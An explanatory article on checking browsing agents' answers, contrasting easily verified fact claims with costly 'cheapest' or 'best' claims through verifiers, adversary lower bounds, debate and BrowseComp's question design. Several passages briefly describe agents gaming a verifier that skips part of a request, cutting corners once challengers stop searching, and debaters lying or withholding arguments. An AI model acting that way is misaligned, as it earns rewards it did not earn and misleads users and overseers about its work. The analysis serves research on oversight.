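# Checking a found fact and checking a "cheapest" or "best" claim in web-browsing tasks

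## What has to be checked in a browsing agent's answer

A browsing agent is an AI system that searches, opens and operates web pages to carry out a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an early commercial example, which uses its own browser to look at pages, type, click and scroll. By the end of 2026 such agents were ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) advertises agents that look for a better deal on an internet bill and watch several websites for apartments within a budget. Shopping is an obvious use. Modern Retail's *Why the AI shopping agent wars will heat up in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI's economic research team and a Harvard economist that about 2% of ChatGPT queries, or some 50 million a day, concern shopping. A typical query is "recommend a laptop under $1,000".

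### Verifiers and rewards

An agent's attempt leaves a trajectory, which is the record of its actions and the screens it saw. Someone then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. People are too slow and too expensive to do this for many thousands of attempts, so developers use a verifier, or judge: a program, often itself a language model, that makes the decision. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define it as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Their sample goal, as it happens, is to book the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston.)

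An agent's closing message does not establish whether it completed the task. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a report of completion as one more claim to verify, and its verifier can abstain when the evidence supports neither success nor failure. A verdict that marks a failed attempt as a success is a false positive.

Verdicts have greater consequences in training than in benchmarks, which use them to count successes. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *VeriCUA*, trained an agent this way on desktop software. A verdict of success gave a reward of 1, any other verdict gave 0, and the agent's task success rose by 3.21 percentage points. The verifier used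 for those rewards agreed with the true outcome in 82% of desktop attempts and in about 63% of attempts on a hard set of web tasks. Training treats a mistaken reward the same as a correct one, so if the verifier never checks some part of a request, the agent earns the same reward for skipping that part as for doing it.

### One laptop, three requests

Take a shopper who wants a light laptop. Any page, product or shop that might be the answer is a candidate.

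Suppose the shopper has a particular laptop in mind, and the agent reports that it weighs under 1.2 kg. A checker can verify this by reading the weight on the manufacturer's specification page, without knowing how many other laptops exist or what they weigh.

Suppose the shopper now asks for a laptop under $800. The agent may have to search for a while, but the checker's job hardly changes. The checker opens the page the agent cites and confirms that the product is a laptop and costs less than $800. The answer is correct even if hundreds of other laptops also qualify.

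Then the shopper asks for the cheapest laptop under 1.2 kg. The agent names one, and the checker opens its page and confirms the reported weight of 1.1 kg and price of $740. The answer can still be wrong, because another shop may sell a 1.15 kg laptop for $690. To find that out, the checker would have to look at pages the agent did not open.

A fact claim is a claim that a given candidate meets the stated conditions. An optimality claim is a claim that no available candidate is better than the one given. Two other claims are closely related to optimality claims. A uniqueness claim is that no other candidate meets the conditions, and a completeness claim is that a list includes everything that belongs on it. A claim's certificate is the evidence that is enough to establish the claim, whoever collected it.

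| Claim | Example | Certificate | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | This laptop weighs under 1.2 kg | The laptop's own specification | The same specification |
| Optimality | No laptop under 1.2 kg costs less than this one | This laptop's weight and price, the price of every other laptop in the range searched, and the weight of each cheaper one | One cheaper laptop under 1.2 kg |
| Uniqueness | Only this laptop under 1.2 kg has a 17-inch screen | This laptop's specification, and enough about every other laptop to rule it out | A second such laptop |
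| Completeness | These six are all the laptops under 1.2 kg that the shop sells | Enough about every other laptop in the shop to rule it out | One missing laptop |

Let $C(x)$ mean "candidate $x$ meets the conditions", $p(x)$ be its price and $R$ be the range searched. The fact claim about a laptop $a$ is $C(a)$. The claim that $a$ is cheapest adds that, for all $x$ in $R$, if $C(x)$ then $p(x) \geq p(a)$. The "for all" makes this claim harder to check. The same difficulty can arise with a simple request for a laptop under $800, since the answer "there are none" is also a claim about every laptop in the range.

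One counterexample is enough to refute a "for all" claim. Wang and colleagues describe a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. A general-purpose model used as a judge produced a request for a slide-by-slide comparison but no verdict, while their trained verifier searched for a slide without notes, found one and stopped. This shortcut works only when the agent has failed, because confirming that every slide has notes requires checking them all.

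Omissions in an agent's answer are easy to miss. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Meta's agent Muse a budget of $200 for presents for five fictional relatives. The agent set itself a limit of $60 for athletic shoes and then suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas both sell plenty of shoes below that price. The suggestion is a fine reply to "find shoes under $60" but a suspect one to "find the best shoes under $60", and only a reader who already knows what the other brands charge would notice. Coverage, the share of relevant candidates that the agent inspected before it answered, was low. This was partly outside the agent's control, because Amazon blocks external agents and Muse could not scan Target's site for suggestions. An automated verifier that repeated the search would probably face the same restrictions.

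### Asymmetry of verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei named the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Answers to the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, are also much easier to check than to find. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, solving and checking take about the same effort. Sometimes checking takes more effort than proposing a solution. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

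The weight of a given laptop, like a sudoku solution, is easier to check than to find. For a "cheapest" claim, the difference in effort depends on what the agent did, and the same wording can result from a full search or from almost none. If the agent compared every light laptop, a checker who repeats the comparison does about the same work. If the agent opened one page and added the word "cheapest", the claim took almost no work to make but still takes a full search to check, as in the diet example.

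Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the asymmetry: how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable.

1. There is an objective truth, so that everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The check has little noise, meaning that its result closely tracks the quality of the solution.
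5. The reward is continuous: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a system can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

Wei offers no measurements, so "proportional" is a figure of speech here. The evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to check, and AI has so far solved them. But Wei also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-check tasks that could have disproved the law. The weaker claim that an easy and accurate check makes training much easier seems safe.

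The task "find the cheapest laptop under 1.2 kg" does better on the five properties than one might expect. It has an objective answer once someone specifies the shops and the date. It also has a continuous reward, because a $690 laptop is a better answer than a $740 one even if nobody knows the lowest price. But checking the answer is slow, and it is also noisy if the verifier reads only the page that the agent cites.

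Wei's essay includes a similar example, the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, can work on this problem, and the essay counts it as having all five properties. That is correct if the check is whether a proposed hexagon holds the eleven and how large it is, but this check doesn't show whether a smaller hexagon would do. Optimisation can proceed without knowing that, because it is enough to check whether each solution is smaller than the last. But a shopper who asked for the cheapest laptop needs to know whether a cheaper one exists, and marking the reply right or wrong in a benchmark requires knowing this too.

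Preparation can make an answer easier to check. A proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial to check against an answer key, which is a correct answer recorded before the test. A set of test cases does a similar job for code. For the laptop, somebody would search the whole range once, write down the winner, and compare each agent's reply with the note. That one exhaustive search serves any number of attempts, as long as the prices hold. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei's example is the request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous ones speeds up the checking but may not include every correct name. A verifier could safely reject a name for being missing from the list only after establishing that the list was complete.

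### The "for all" objection

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Much of the intuition for that claim comes from computer science, particularly from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution. The post points out that NP is selected for easy checking, so it supports only a much narrower claim about problems of that kind. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

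The halting example is a weak guide to shopping. The halting problem is hard because it requires one method that works on any program, but many particular programs obviously halt. The number of laptops on sale is also finite. The discussion under the post comes closer to the problem of finding the cheapest laptop.

One commenter objected that the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday life and has little to do with NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. The reply was that people mostly encounter such tasks because they choose them, since work that is easy to check is the easiest to outsource. These checks are also easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything. A reviewer who had to guarantee that no error remained would have a much harder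 job. Checking gets hard when a claim covers all cases, as in "this software has no security holes".

The objector replied, reasonably, that although it may be very hard to tell whether code has a hole, a correct report of one is quite easy to confirm, and other AI systems can supply the reports. Another commenter accepted this but asked what it achieves, since fixing reported holes one by one never shows that none are left. Both points apply to the laptop. If a rival agent finds the $690 machine, a checker can confirm it in a minute and reject the $740 answer. If no rival finds a cheaper one, the checker learns something about how hard the rivals looked, but has only indirect evidence about whether a cheaper laptop is on sale.

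Others in the thread objected that "verifying" properly means checking a proof, and that the post's program-writer had supplied none. A browsing agent can be asked to supply proof with its answer. This works very well for a fact claim, because the agent can give a link. For a "cheapest" or "best" claim, the agent can collect the evidence, but that evidence still concerns every other candidate, and the checker has to read it all or trust a substitute for it. Another commenter noted that checking an exhaustive list need never be harder than producing it, because the checker can produce the list again and compare. Similarly, the checker can always verify a "cheapest" claim by repeating the search, if prices have not changed.

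### "Cheapest" and "best"

A check can also be hard because nobody has said what would count as passing it. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 LessWrong post on testing AI with realistic tasks, calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate. It distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals but results that are hard to check.

In the discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), one comment says that a shopper could not write down a test for which fridge is best by the shopper's own long-term values. A formal proof that one fridge is best would not help either, because the shopper could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. A reply says the problem is the missing definition, not a lack of computing power, because someone with a function that scores fridges could evaluate each one and pick the best.

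A scoring function makes "the best fridge" precise, but checking the answer still takes a lot of work. Evaluating each fridge is easy only for a computer that already has the list, and a browsing agent has to find every fridge and open its page. In ordinary use, "best" is often both vague and laborious to check.

A "cheapest" claim is hard to check mostly because it takes a lot of searching, but the word is also somewhat vague. The shopper may or may not count refurbished machines, delivery charges or shops abroad. Rosset and colleagues handle this kind of vagueness by having their verifier assess whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume, for instance, that most people accept rounding $5.95 to $6, and that someone who wants a restaurant table cares little which booking site it comes from. Such rules are sensible and settle questions that searching can't, but finding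 out whether a $690 laptop exists still takes a search.

For training, the vagueness of "best" is probably a more serious problem than the difficulty of checking "cheapest". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which concerns rewards for coding agents, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people intend, that the intention is itself underspecified, and that optimisation widens the gap between the proxy and the intention. A developer can at least measure this gap for "cheapest" by paying for a thorough search on a sample of requests, whereas two careful people may read the same shop pages and still disagree about which answer to reward as "best".

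*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Market Business News, 2026) reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University in which eight language models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop where they had to request each piece of information. When the goal was specific (the lowest price per weight) and inspection was free, the models picked the product with the lowest unit price in 94% of sessions. A vaguer goal lowered that to 89%. Keeping the goal specific but charging a simulated $10 per inspection lowered it to 83%. With both the vague goal and the charge, it fell to 29%, and the models often did not look up the package weight at all. The other 71% of choices were not clearly errors, because a buyer who asks vaguely has not clearly asked for the lowest unit price, and a verifier given only that buyer's instruction would have trouble marking them wrong.

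## Why certifying the lowest of a thousand prices takes a thousand readings

In the McGill coffee experiment, the models sometimes had to pay for each inspection. A fee like this also lets us calculate exactly what a check costs. Suppose a search covers 1,000 web pages, each showing one price that doesn't change. Anyone who reads a page pays one unit, and nobody knows anything about a price before reading it.

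Suppose a shopper wants a laptop for less than $700, and exactly one of the thousand pages shows a price that low. An agent that opens the pages in random order reads about 500 on average to find the right one, because that page is equally likely to be in any position. The checker then needs to read only that page.

Now the shopper asks for the lowest price, and the agent replies that it is $690, on page 412. The checker opens page 412, sees $690, and goes on to the other pages. It could read 999 pages without finding a lower price and then see $650 on the last one.

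### The adversary argument

No method can certify the lowest of a thousand prices with fewer than a thousand readings. Computer scientists prove this with an adversary argument, which pits any proposed method against an imaginary opponent who makes up the prices as the checker asks for them.

1. The checker opens pages in any order, choosing each one in the light of the prices so far. The opponent answers $690 for page 412 and $700 for every other page.
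2. The checker stops with at least one page unread, say page 87, and gives a verdict.
3. Two complete sets of prices now fit everything the checker saw. In one set, page 87 shows $700, so $690 is the lowest price. In the other, page 87 shows $650, so it isn't.
4. The checker saw the same thing in both cases, so the verdict is the same in both, and in one of them it is wrong.

(If the unread page is 412 itself, the opponent can raise its price to $750.) A checker that is never wrong must therefore read all 1,000 pages before it confirms the claim. The proof makes no assumption about how the checker chooses pages, so a more intelligent checker must read just as many. The proof also applies to real shops, which set their prices beforehand, because no algorithm can tell a malicious adversary from an honest user who chose the input in advance, as Erickson (2010) points out in *Lower Bounds*.

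Textbooks usually present this problem as finding the largest of $n$ different numbers rather than the smallest, and they count comparisons between two numbers instead of readings. Erickson's adversary answers as if the numbers were 1 to $n$ in order. After each comparison, it marks the smaller number. After fewer than $n-1$ comparisons, at least one number besides $n$ is still unmarked. The adversary can change that number to $n+1$, which makes it the largest, without contradicting any earlier answer. So finding the maximum takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, and a scan that keeps the largest number so far takes exactly that many.

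OpenDSA's *Finding the Maximum Value* has a shorter proof that finding the largest of $n$ numbers takes at least $n-1$ comparisons. Every number except the winner must lose at least once, and each comparison produces at most one new loser. It also warns against the tempting but wrong argument that the winner must be compared with every other number. For instance, a knockout tournament with 1,000 players takes 999 matches, but the champion plays at most ten of them.

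Knowing the right answer in advance doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to confirm it. Someone checking that a number is the maximum still needs evidence that each of the other 999 numbers lost a comparison, and each comparison produces at most one loser. Verifying the maximum therefore takes 999 comparisons, the same as finding it.

The unread-page argument gives a weaker result when applied to comparisons instead of readings. In *Adversarial Lower Bounds*, Klappenecker uses it to show that finding the minimum of $n$ numbers takes at least $n/2$ comparisons, since every number must be compared at least once and each comparison involves two. After 500 comparisons, a checker may have compared all 1,000 numbers, but 500 of them could still be the lowest. A reading gives the price, so one reading per page is enough to find the lowest.

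### Certificates for yes and no

A decision tree is a simple model of computation that counts only how many parts of the input an algorithm reads. For this model, *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) defines a certificate as a set of input values that fixes the answer, whatever the remaining values are. The certificate complexity of a question is the size of the smallest certificate for the worst-case input.

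For the pages, let $x_i$ be 1 if page $i$ meets some condition and 0 if it does not. "Some page qualifies" is then the function $\mathrm{OR}_n$, which equals 1 if at least one $x_i$ is 1. A single 1 settles a yes. To settle a no, the checker needs all $n$ zeros, because any missing value could be a 1:

$$C^{(1)}(\mathrm{OR}_n) = 1, \qquad C^{(0)}(\mathrm{OR}_n) = n.$$

Claiming that an agent found the lowest price among a thousand pages means claiming that no other page shows a lower one. Proving this takes a thousand readings, one to confirm the price on the agent's page and 999 to confirm that none of the other pages shows a lower price.

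The number of pages the agent has to read also depends on how many qualify. *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006) shows that an adversary can keep any algorithm in doubt until the last question by answering 0 to the first $n-1$. So the average of 500 readings holds only when exactly one page qualifies. When no page qualifies, the agent has to read all 1,000 pages to be sure, and so does anyone who wants to confirm the result.

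In this model, a question can be only moderately hard to answer if both a yes and a no are easy to check. Arora and Barak prove that if every yes and every no has a certificate of at most $c$ readings, then some search strategy settles the question in at most $c^2$ readings. With certificates of at most ten readings, a search of 1,000 pages would never need more than 100 readings. A benchmark designer who wants long searches with very short checks therefore has to use questions that are easy to check in only one direction, such as "find a page that qualifies".

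### Short tours and shortest tours

Complexity theory makes a similar distinction for problems where the effort lies in computing. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The claim "there is a tour shorter than $k$" is easy to check given the tour, since the checker only adds up the distances. The claim is therefore in NP, where yes answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. The claim "no tour is shorter than this one" is in coNP, where no answers have such certificates. A shorter tour would refute the claim, but no known type of short certificate works for every true claim of this kind.

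University of Waterloo's *Moats* says that solving an instance means finding a shortest tour and also knowing that no better one is possible. Verifying that a tour of Sweden was the shortest took 84.8 CPU years (years of work by a single processor). University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* gives a total of about 136 CPU years for a problem with 85,900 cities. Anyone with a list of the distances could add up the length of either tour in a fraction of a second.

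Arora and Barak offer a rough analogy in which a small certificate for yes corresponds to NP and a small certificate for no corresponds to coNP. Most researchers believe that shortest tours have no short certificates in general, because such certificates would make NP and coNP the same class. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, but the need for 1,000 readings doesn't depend on that conjecture because it follows from counting.

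The two problems are also hard for different reasons. All the distances in a tour are known from the start, so a better algorithm can shorten the work, and algorithms have improved enormously. Computation can't supply the price on an unread page. Still, 1,000 readings is manageable. The work of checking a "cheapest" claim grows in proportion to the number of pages, while the number of possible tours grows far faster than the number of cities.

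### What makes an optimality claim cheaper to certify

The adversary argument assumes that an unread page could show any price. A checker who has reliable information about the unread pages can stop sooner.

**A trusted sorted list.** If a shop lists all 1,000 offers from cheapest to most expensive and the checker trusts the order, one reading is enough. An extra condition adds more readings. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 laptops weigh under 1.2 kg and that weight is unrelated to price. The checker then reads about 20 offers on average to reach the first light one. Light laptops tend to cost more, so the real figure is probably higher. Under WebJudge, an automatic judge for web tasks, agents are expected to use a site's sort function for words such as "cheapest". But the order is itself a claim about every page, so a checker who doubts it, perhaps because sponsored offers can take the top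 places, is back to 1,000 readings.

The sort button doesn't contradict the proof, because the bound of $n-1$ depends on which questions are allowed, as Erickson's notes explain. The bound holds for comparisons between two numbers, and even between polynomial formulas in the numbers. But if any yes-or-no question is allowed, such as whether the position of the largest number is odd, ten questions are enough to find the largest of 1,000. Erickson calls such questions "unreasonable", but a shop can answer them from its database, which already holds all its prices.

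A known lower bound can reduce the number of prices you need to read. Suppose the manufacturer forbids shops to sell the laptop for less than $690, and the shops obey. A page that shows $690 then proves that no shop charges less, so you don't need to read the other 999. If you know only that no shop can go below $650, a price of $690 is still at most $40 above the lowest.

Some problems have enough structure for us to calculate a tight bound. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, mention dual certificates, which efficiently confirm the best solution in convex optimisation. For example, suppose a café needs at least 10 kg of coffee, of which at least 4 kg must be decaffeinated. Ordinary coffee costs $20 a kilo and decaffeinated $30. The café must pay at least $20 for each of the 10 kilos and an extra $10 for each of the 4 decaffeinated kilos, so no acceptable order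 can cost less than $200 + $40 = $240. An order of 6 kg ordinary and 4 kg decaffeinated costs exactly $240, so we know it is the cheapest without checking the infinitely many alternatives. Programs for the travelling salesman problem also use lower bounds, to discard whole groups of tours without listing them. Prices set by 1,000 unrelated sellers have no such structure, so the bound has to come from outside information.

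Often no single list has the right order. Suppose 1,000 shops sell the same laptop and the shopper wants the lowest total of price and delivery. One trusted site ranks the shops by price, lowest first, and another ranks them by delivery charge. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, by Fagin, Lotem and Naor, analyses the threshold algorithm, which reads down both lists together. Whenever it meets a shop in one list, it looks up that shop's other figure and calculates the total. It also adds the last price and the last delivery charge it has read to get the threshold. No shop it hasn't met yet can have a total below the threshold, because both of that shop's figures come further down the lists.

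| Row | From the price list | From the delivery list | Lowest total so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop A: $700 + $30 = $730 | Shop E: $745 + $0 = $745 | $730 | $700 + $0 = $700 |
| 2 | Shop B: $704 + $5 = $709 | Shop F: $738 + $2 = $740 | $709 | $704 + $2 = $706 |
| 3 | Shop C: $709 + $18 = $727 | Shop B again: $709 | $709 | $709 + $5 = $714 |

After row 2 the algorithm has to go on, since an unseen shop might charge $704 and $2 and beat shop B by $3. After row 3 every unseen shop costs at least $714 in total, so shop B's $709 is the lowest. The search has used six list entries and five look-ups, 11 readings out of 2,000 figures. (The published version repeats one look-up to save memory.)

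Fagin and colleagues state the method for highest scores and for any rule under which improving one part never makes the total worse. They prove that stopping earlier would give a wrong answer on some database, again by inventing an unseen candidate. They also prove that the algorithm is never far from the best possible. With two lists, and look-ups that count the same as list entries, it needs at most about four times as many readings as any other method that always gets the right answer, apart from a fixed extra number. The comparison excludes methods that make lucky guesses about shops they haven't seen in a list. They describe the least work possible as the work needed for the shortest proof that the answer is right, which is much like a smallest certificate.

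The number of readings saved depends on the data. If the shops with low prices charge the most for delivery, the threshold rises slowly and the shopper has to read far down both lists. A shopper who stops early still gets a guarantee. After row 2 in the example, no shop can be more than $3 cheaper than shop B.

An agent that has read all 1,000 pages can save a complete log of what it saw. A checker must still read 1,000 entries, but each is quicker to read than a live page. If opening a live page takes ten seconds, repeating the search takes about two and three-quarter hours. A person who reads one line of the log per second finishes in about 17 minutes, and a short program finds the lowest entry almost instantly. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar record, made up of computer code and stored data that together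 certify the tour as the shortest.

A checker can verify a proof about distances from the data alone, but with a log of prices, the checker has to trust that each entry matches its page and that the log covers every page in the range. If the agent never came across a shop, the log won't show that the shop is missing.

### Random samples

A checker who can't read all 1,000 pages might read 60 at random. Suppose none of them shows a price below the agent's $690. If 50 or more pages had a lower price, the chance of missing all of them would be at most about 4%. So the checker can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the pages have a lower price.

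This is useful for catching a careless agent, but it is very weak evidence that $690 is the lowest price. If exactly one of the 1,000 pages is cheaper, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take 950 readings, so accepting a 5% risk of error saves only 5% of the readings. If the checker accepts no errors, randomness doesn't reduce the number of readings needed. Arora and Barak note that a randomised method that always gives the right answer needs, on average for the worst input, at least as many readings as the certificate complexity.

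A training reward based on the sample would give agents little reason to finish a search, because an agent that names the second-cheapest page passes 94% of the time, and one that names the 20th-cheapest still passes about 31% of the time. Spot checks on a log have the same limits. If an agent leaves out or alters the one entry that matters, checking 60 random pages will usually miss it.

A random sample also requires a list of all the pages to draw from. A browsing agent usually has only search results, and a search engine's first 60 results are not a random sample.

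### Paying someone to find a lower price

Reading a single $650 page is enough to refute the $690 answer, so it can make sense to pay a challenger for finding such a page.

The idea comes from a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, have two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Their opening example is a request for a holiday destination. Alice answers "Alaska", and the judge has no way of telling whether a better answer exists. Bob answers "Bali". If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best one at the start, because otherwise Bob names a better one. In symbols, Alice needs an answer $x$ such that the judge accepts it against every reply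 $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

where $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's decision. The judge still looks at only one $y$. Finding the most damaging one is Bob's job.

The exchange can continue. Alice objects that Bob's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. In the laptop case, the first agent might object that the $650 machine is refurbished, and the challenger might point to the line on the page that describes it as new. Alice cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii during the exchange, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

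Irving and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen non-black pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two opposing programs chose the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance. But both opponents could see the whole image. In the price search, this would be like having two rivals who had already read all 1,000 pages.

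In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits a judge has to read when two opponents with unlimited computing power can both see the entire input. To decide whether any of 1,000 pages has a lower price than the one the agent found, the judge reads 11 bits. Ten identify the page that the challenger points to, and one shows whether it is cheaper. For more complicated questions, one side writes out an entire calculation, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

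Debate can also check completeness claims, where pointing to one page may not be enough. Suppose an agent says that exactly six of the 1,000 pages qualify, and the true number is five. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that applies directly here. The agent says how many of the six are in the first 500 pages and how many are in the second 500. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and the challenger picks a wrong one. The agent then splits that half and its count in the same way, and after about ten rounds the dispute is about a single page, which the judge reads.

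All these savings reduce the judge's work, but someone still has to do the search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does reduce the honest side's work, from a number of steps that could grow exponentially with the size of the problem to one that grows only polynomially. This doesn't help with the laptop search, because 1,000 readings for 1,000 pages is already polynomial growth.

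### When the challenger finds nothing

A challenger who reports no cheaper page may have read every page or none. Suppose the checker starts by thinking it equally likely that the agent is right and that exactly one of the thousand pages lists a lower price. If the challenger reads 60 random pages and finds nothing cheaper, the chance that a cheaper page exists falls from 50% to 48%. If the challenger reads 900, it falls to 9%.

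Whether the challenger reads that many pages depends partly on the reward. Suppose a reading costs one cent and 5% of the agent's answers can be beaten, each by a single page. Then each reading has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and the search is worth starting only if the reward is more than $200. If the agent improves until only 1% of its answers can be beaten, the reward has to exceed $1,000. A reliable agent makes challenging unprofitable, and once nobody is searching, the agent can cut corners without losing anything. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar cycle in training, in which both agents become honest, forget how to point out flaws, and then lose for a while to one that has gone back to lying.

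Irving and colleagues also want opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger agent could tell lies that its rival cannot refute, and they suggest using two copies of the same model. I expect this to work less well for web searches than for arguments, because two copies will probably type similar queries and miss the same shops. There is also some evidence that stronger agents' mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues did not test web searches, but they had 15 language models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and found that judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models.

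*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. One requirement is evidence that the debaters are not passing up good arguments they could have found, and the paper says nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. One of its suggestions is to train the challenger further while leaving the first agent unchanged. If the first agent's reward hardly falls, the challenger was probably missing few of its errors before. The paper also discusses arguments with a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. A shopping example is a cheaper laptop on a site that blocks both agents, which neither would find even with larger rewards and more training.

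For prices, at least, a developer can measure how well a challenger searches. The developer reads all 1,000 pages for a few requests, gives the challenger the second-cheapest page as the answer to beat, and counts how often it finds the cheapest. If a challenger succeeds in 90 of 100 such trials, then when a cheaper page exists, it will fail to find one about one time in ten, provided that the trials resemble real requests and the challenger can't tell the two apart.

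## How BrowseComp builds questions backwards from a known fact

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025, each with one short answer. Wei, first author of the paper that introduced it, says finding an answer often means browsing hundreds of websites. Checking an answer is much quicker because the question writers started from a known fact and worked backwards.

*LakeQA* (2026), a paper about a different benchmark, describes BrowseComp's procedure. A writer starts with a known fact as the answer and adds conditions to the question until only that answer fits. The writer then runs up to five simple searches to check that none reveals the answer, and confirms that leading AI systems of the time, including OpenAI's deep research agent, also fail to find it. If another person finds the answer within ten minutes, the writer adds more conditions.

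*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for the Chinese web. One of its questions asks for a well-known television drama. The second female lead entered show business in 1993, the first female lead's current husband comes from the city of Huzhou, and the male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala six years later. The answer is *Love of Parents*. Many actresses started out in 1993 and many actors have appeared on the gala, but very few dramas fit all three clues.

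### One novel out of 40,000

Suppose, as an invented example, that publishers brought out 40,000 first novels in English in the 1990s, and a question writer picks an obscure one called *The Ninth Ferry*. The writer looks up some facts about it and turns them into conditions. Assume the conditions are unrelated, so that former nurses, for example, are no more likely than other authors to write about islands.

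| Condition | Share of novels that meet it | Novels that meet it | Other novels that meet it and every condition above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author had worked as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 800 | about 800 |
| The story takes place on an island | 1 in 20 | 2,000 | about 40 |
| The dedication is to a schoolteacher | 1 in 40 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| The publisher closed within two years | 1 in 20 | 2,000 | about 0.05 |

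Each condition fits at least 800 novels, but a novel picked at random has only a 1 in 800,000 chance of meeting all four.

The question needs a fourth condition because *The Ninth Ferry* is probably not the only novel that meets the first three. The writer chose those conditions to fit it, but the other 39,999 novels each have their ordinary chance of meeting them. On average, one other novel meets all three, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The fourth condition lowers that chance to about 5%.

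Suppose a solver finds a reliable list of the 800 novels by former nurses. The solver goes through them in random order, checks where each story takes place, and looks up the dedication only for the island novels. This means reading a little over 420 web pages on average. Without such a list, the solver might have to work through tens of thousands of novels. A checker who already has the title needs about four pages: a biography of the author, a review, the dedication, and a notice that the publisher closed.

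### Matching the key and checking the conditions

People who call these questions easy to check may have either of two operations in mind.

One way to check an agent's answer is to compare it with the answer key. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark modeled on BrowseComp, prints the instructions for its judge. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the recorded answer, and must decide only whether the answers match. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. Because the judge opens no web pages, a question with forty conditions takes hardly longer to grade than one with four.

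Comparing an answer with the key is fast, but it can reward an agent that reached the right answer by the wrong route. One LiveBrowseComp question gives a series of clues to a security flaw in an email marketing tool and asks for the year of the flaw, which is 2020. An agent that identifies the wrong tool can still answer 2020. Titles and names are safer answers because an agent rarely reaches the correct one through a mistaken search.

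The other operation is to confirm, without an answer key, that a candidate meets every condition. A user who receives *The Ninth Ferry* from an agent has to do this. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long it takes. The team wanted a fixed library of documents on which researchers could test agents without the live web, but BrowseComp supplies only answers, not the pages that support them. So they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find a supporting page for every clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the team lost another 137 because they could not download at least one cited page. Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005.

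The students spent over 400 hours on this, or about 24 minutes per question, although they started with the answer and a set of pages. They spent some of that time marking the exact passages that supported each clue. When the evidence fell short, they also had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Wei's criteria for a verifiable task allow a few seconds, which is enough to match an answer to the key. An ordinary reader checking the evidence would be quicker than the students but would still need much longer than that.

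830 of the 1,005 questions passed. Most of the rest failed because the students couldn't gather enough evidence with reasonable effort, which leaves an answer unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is wrong.
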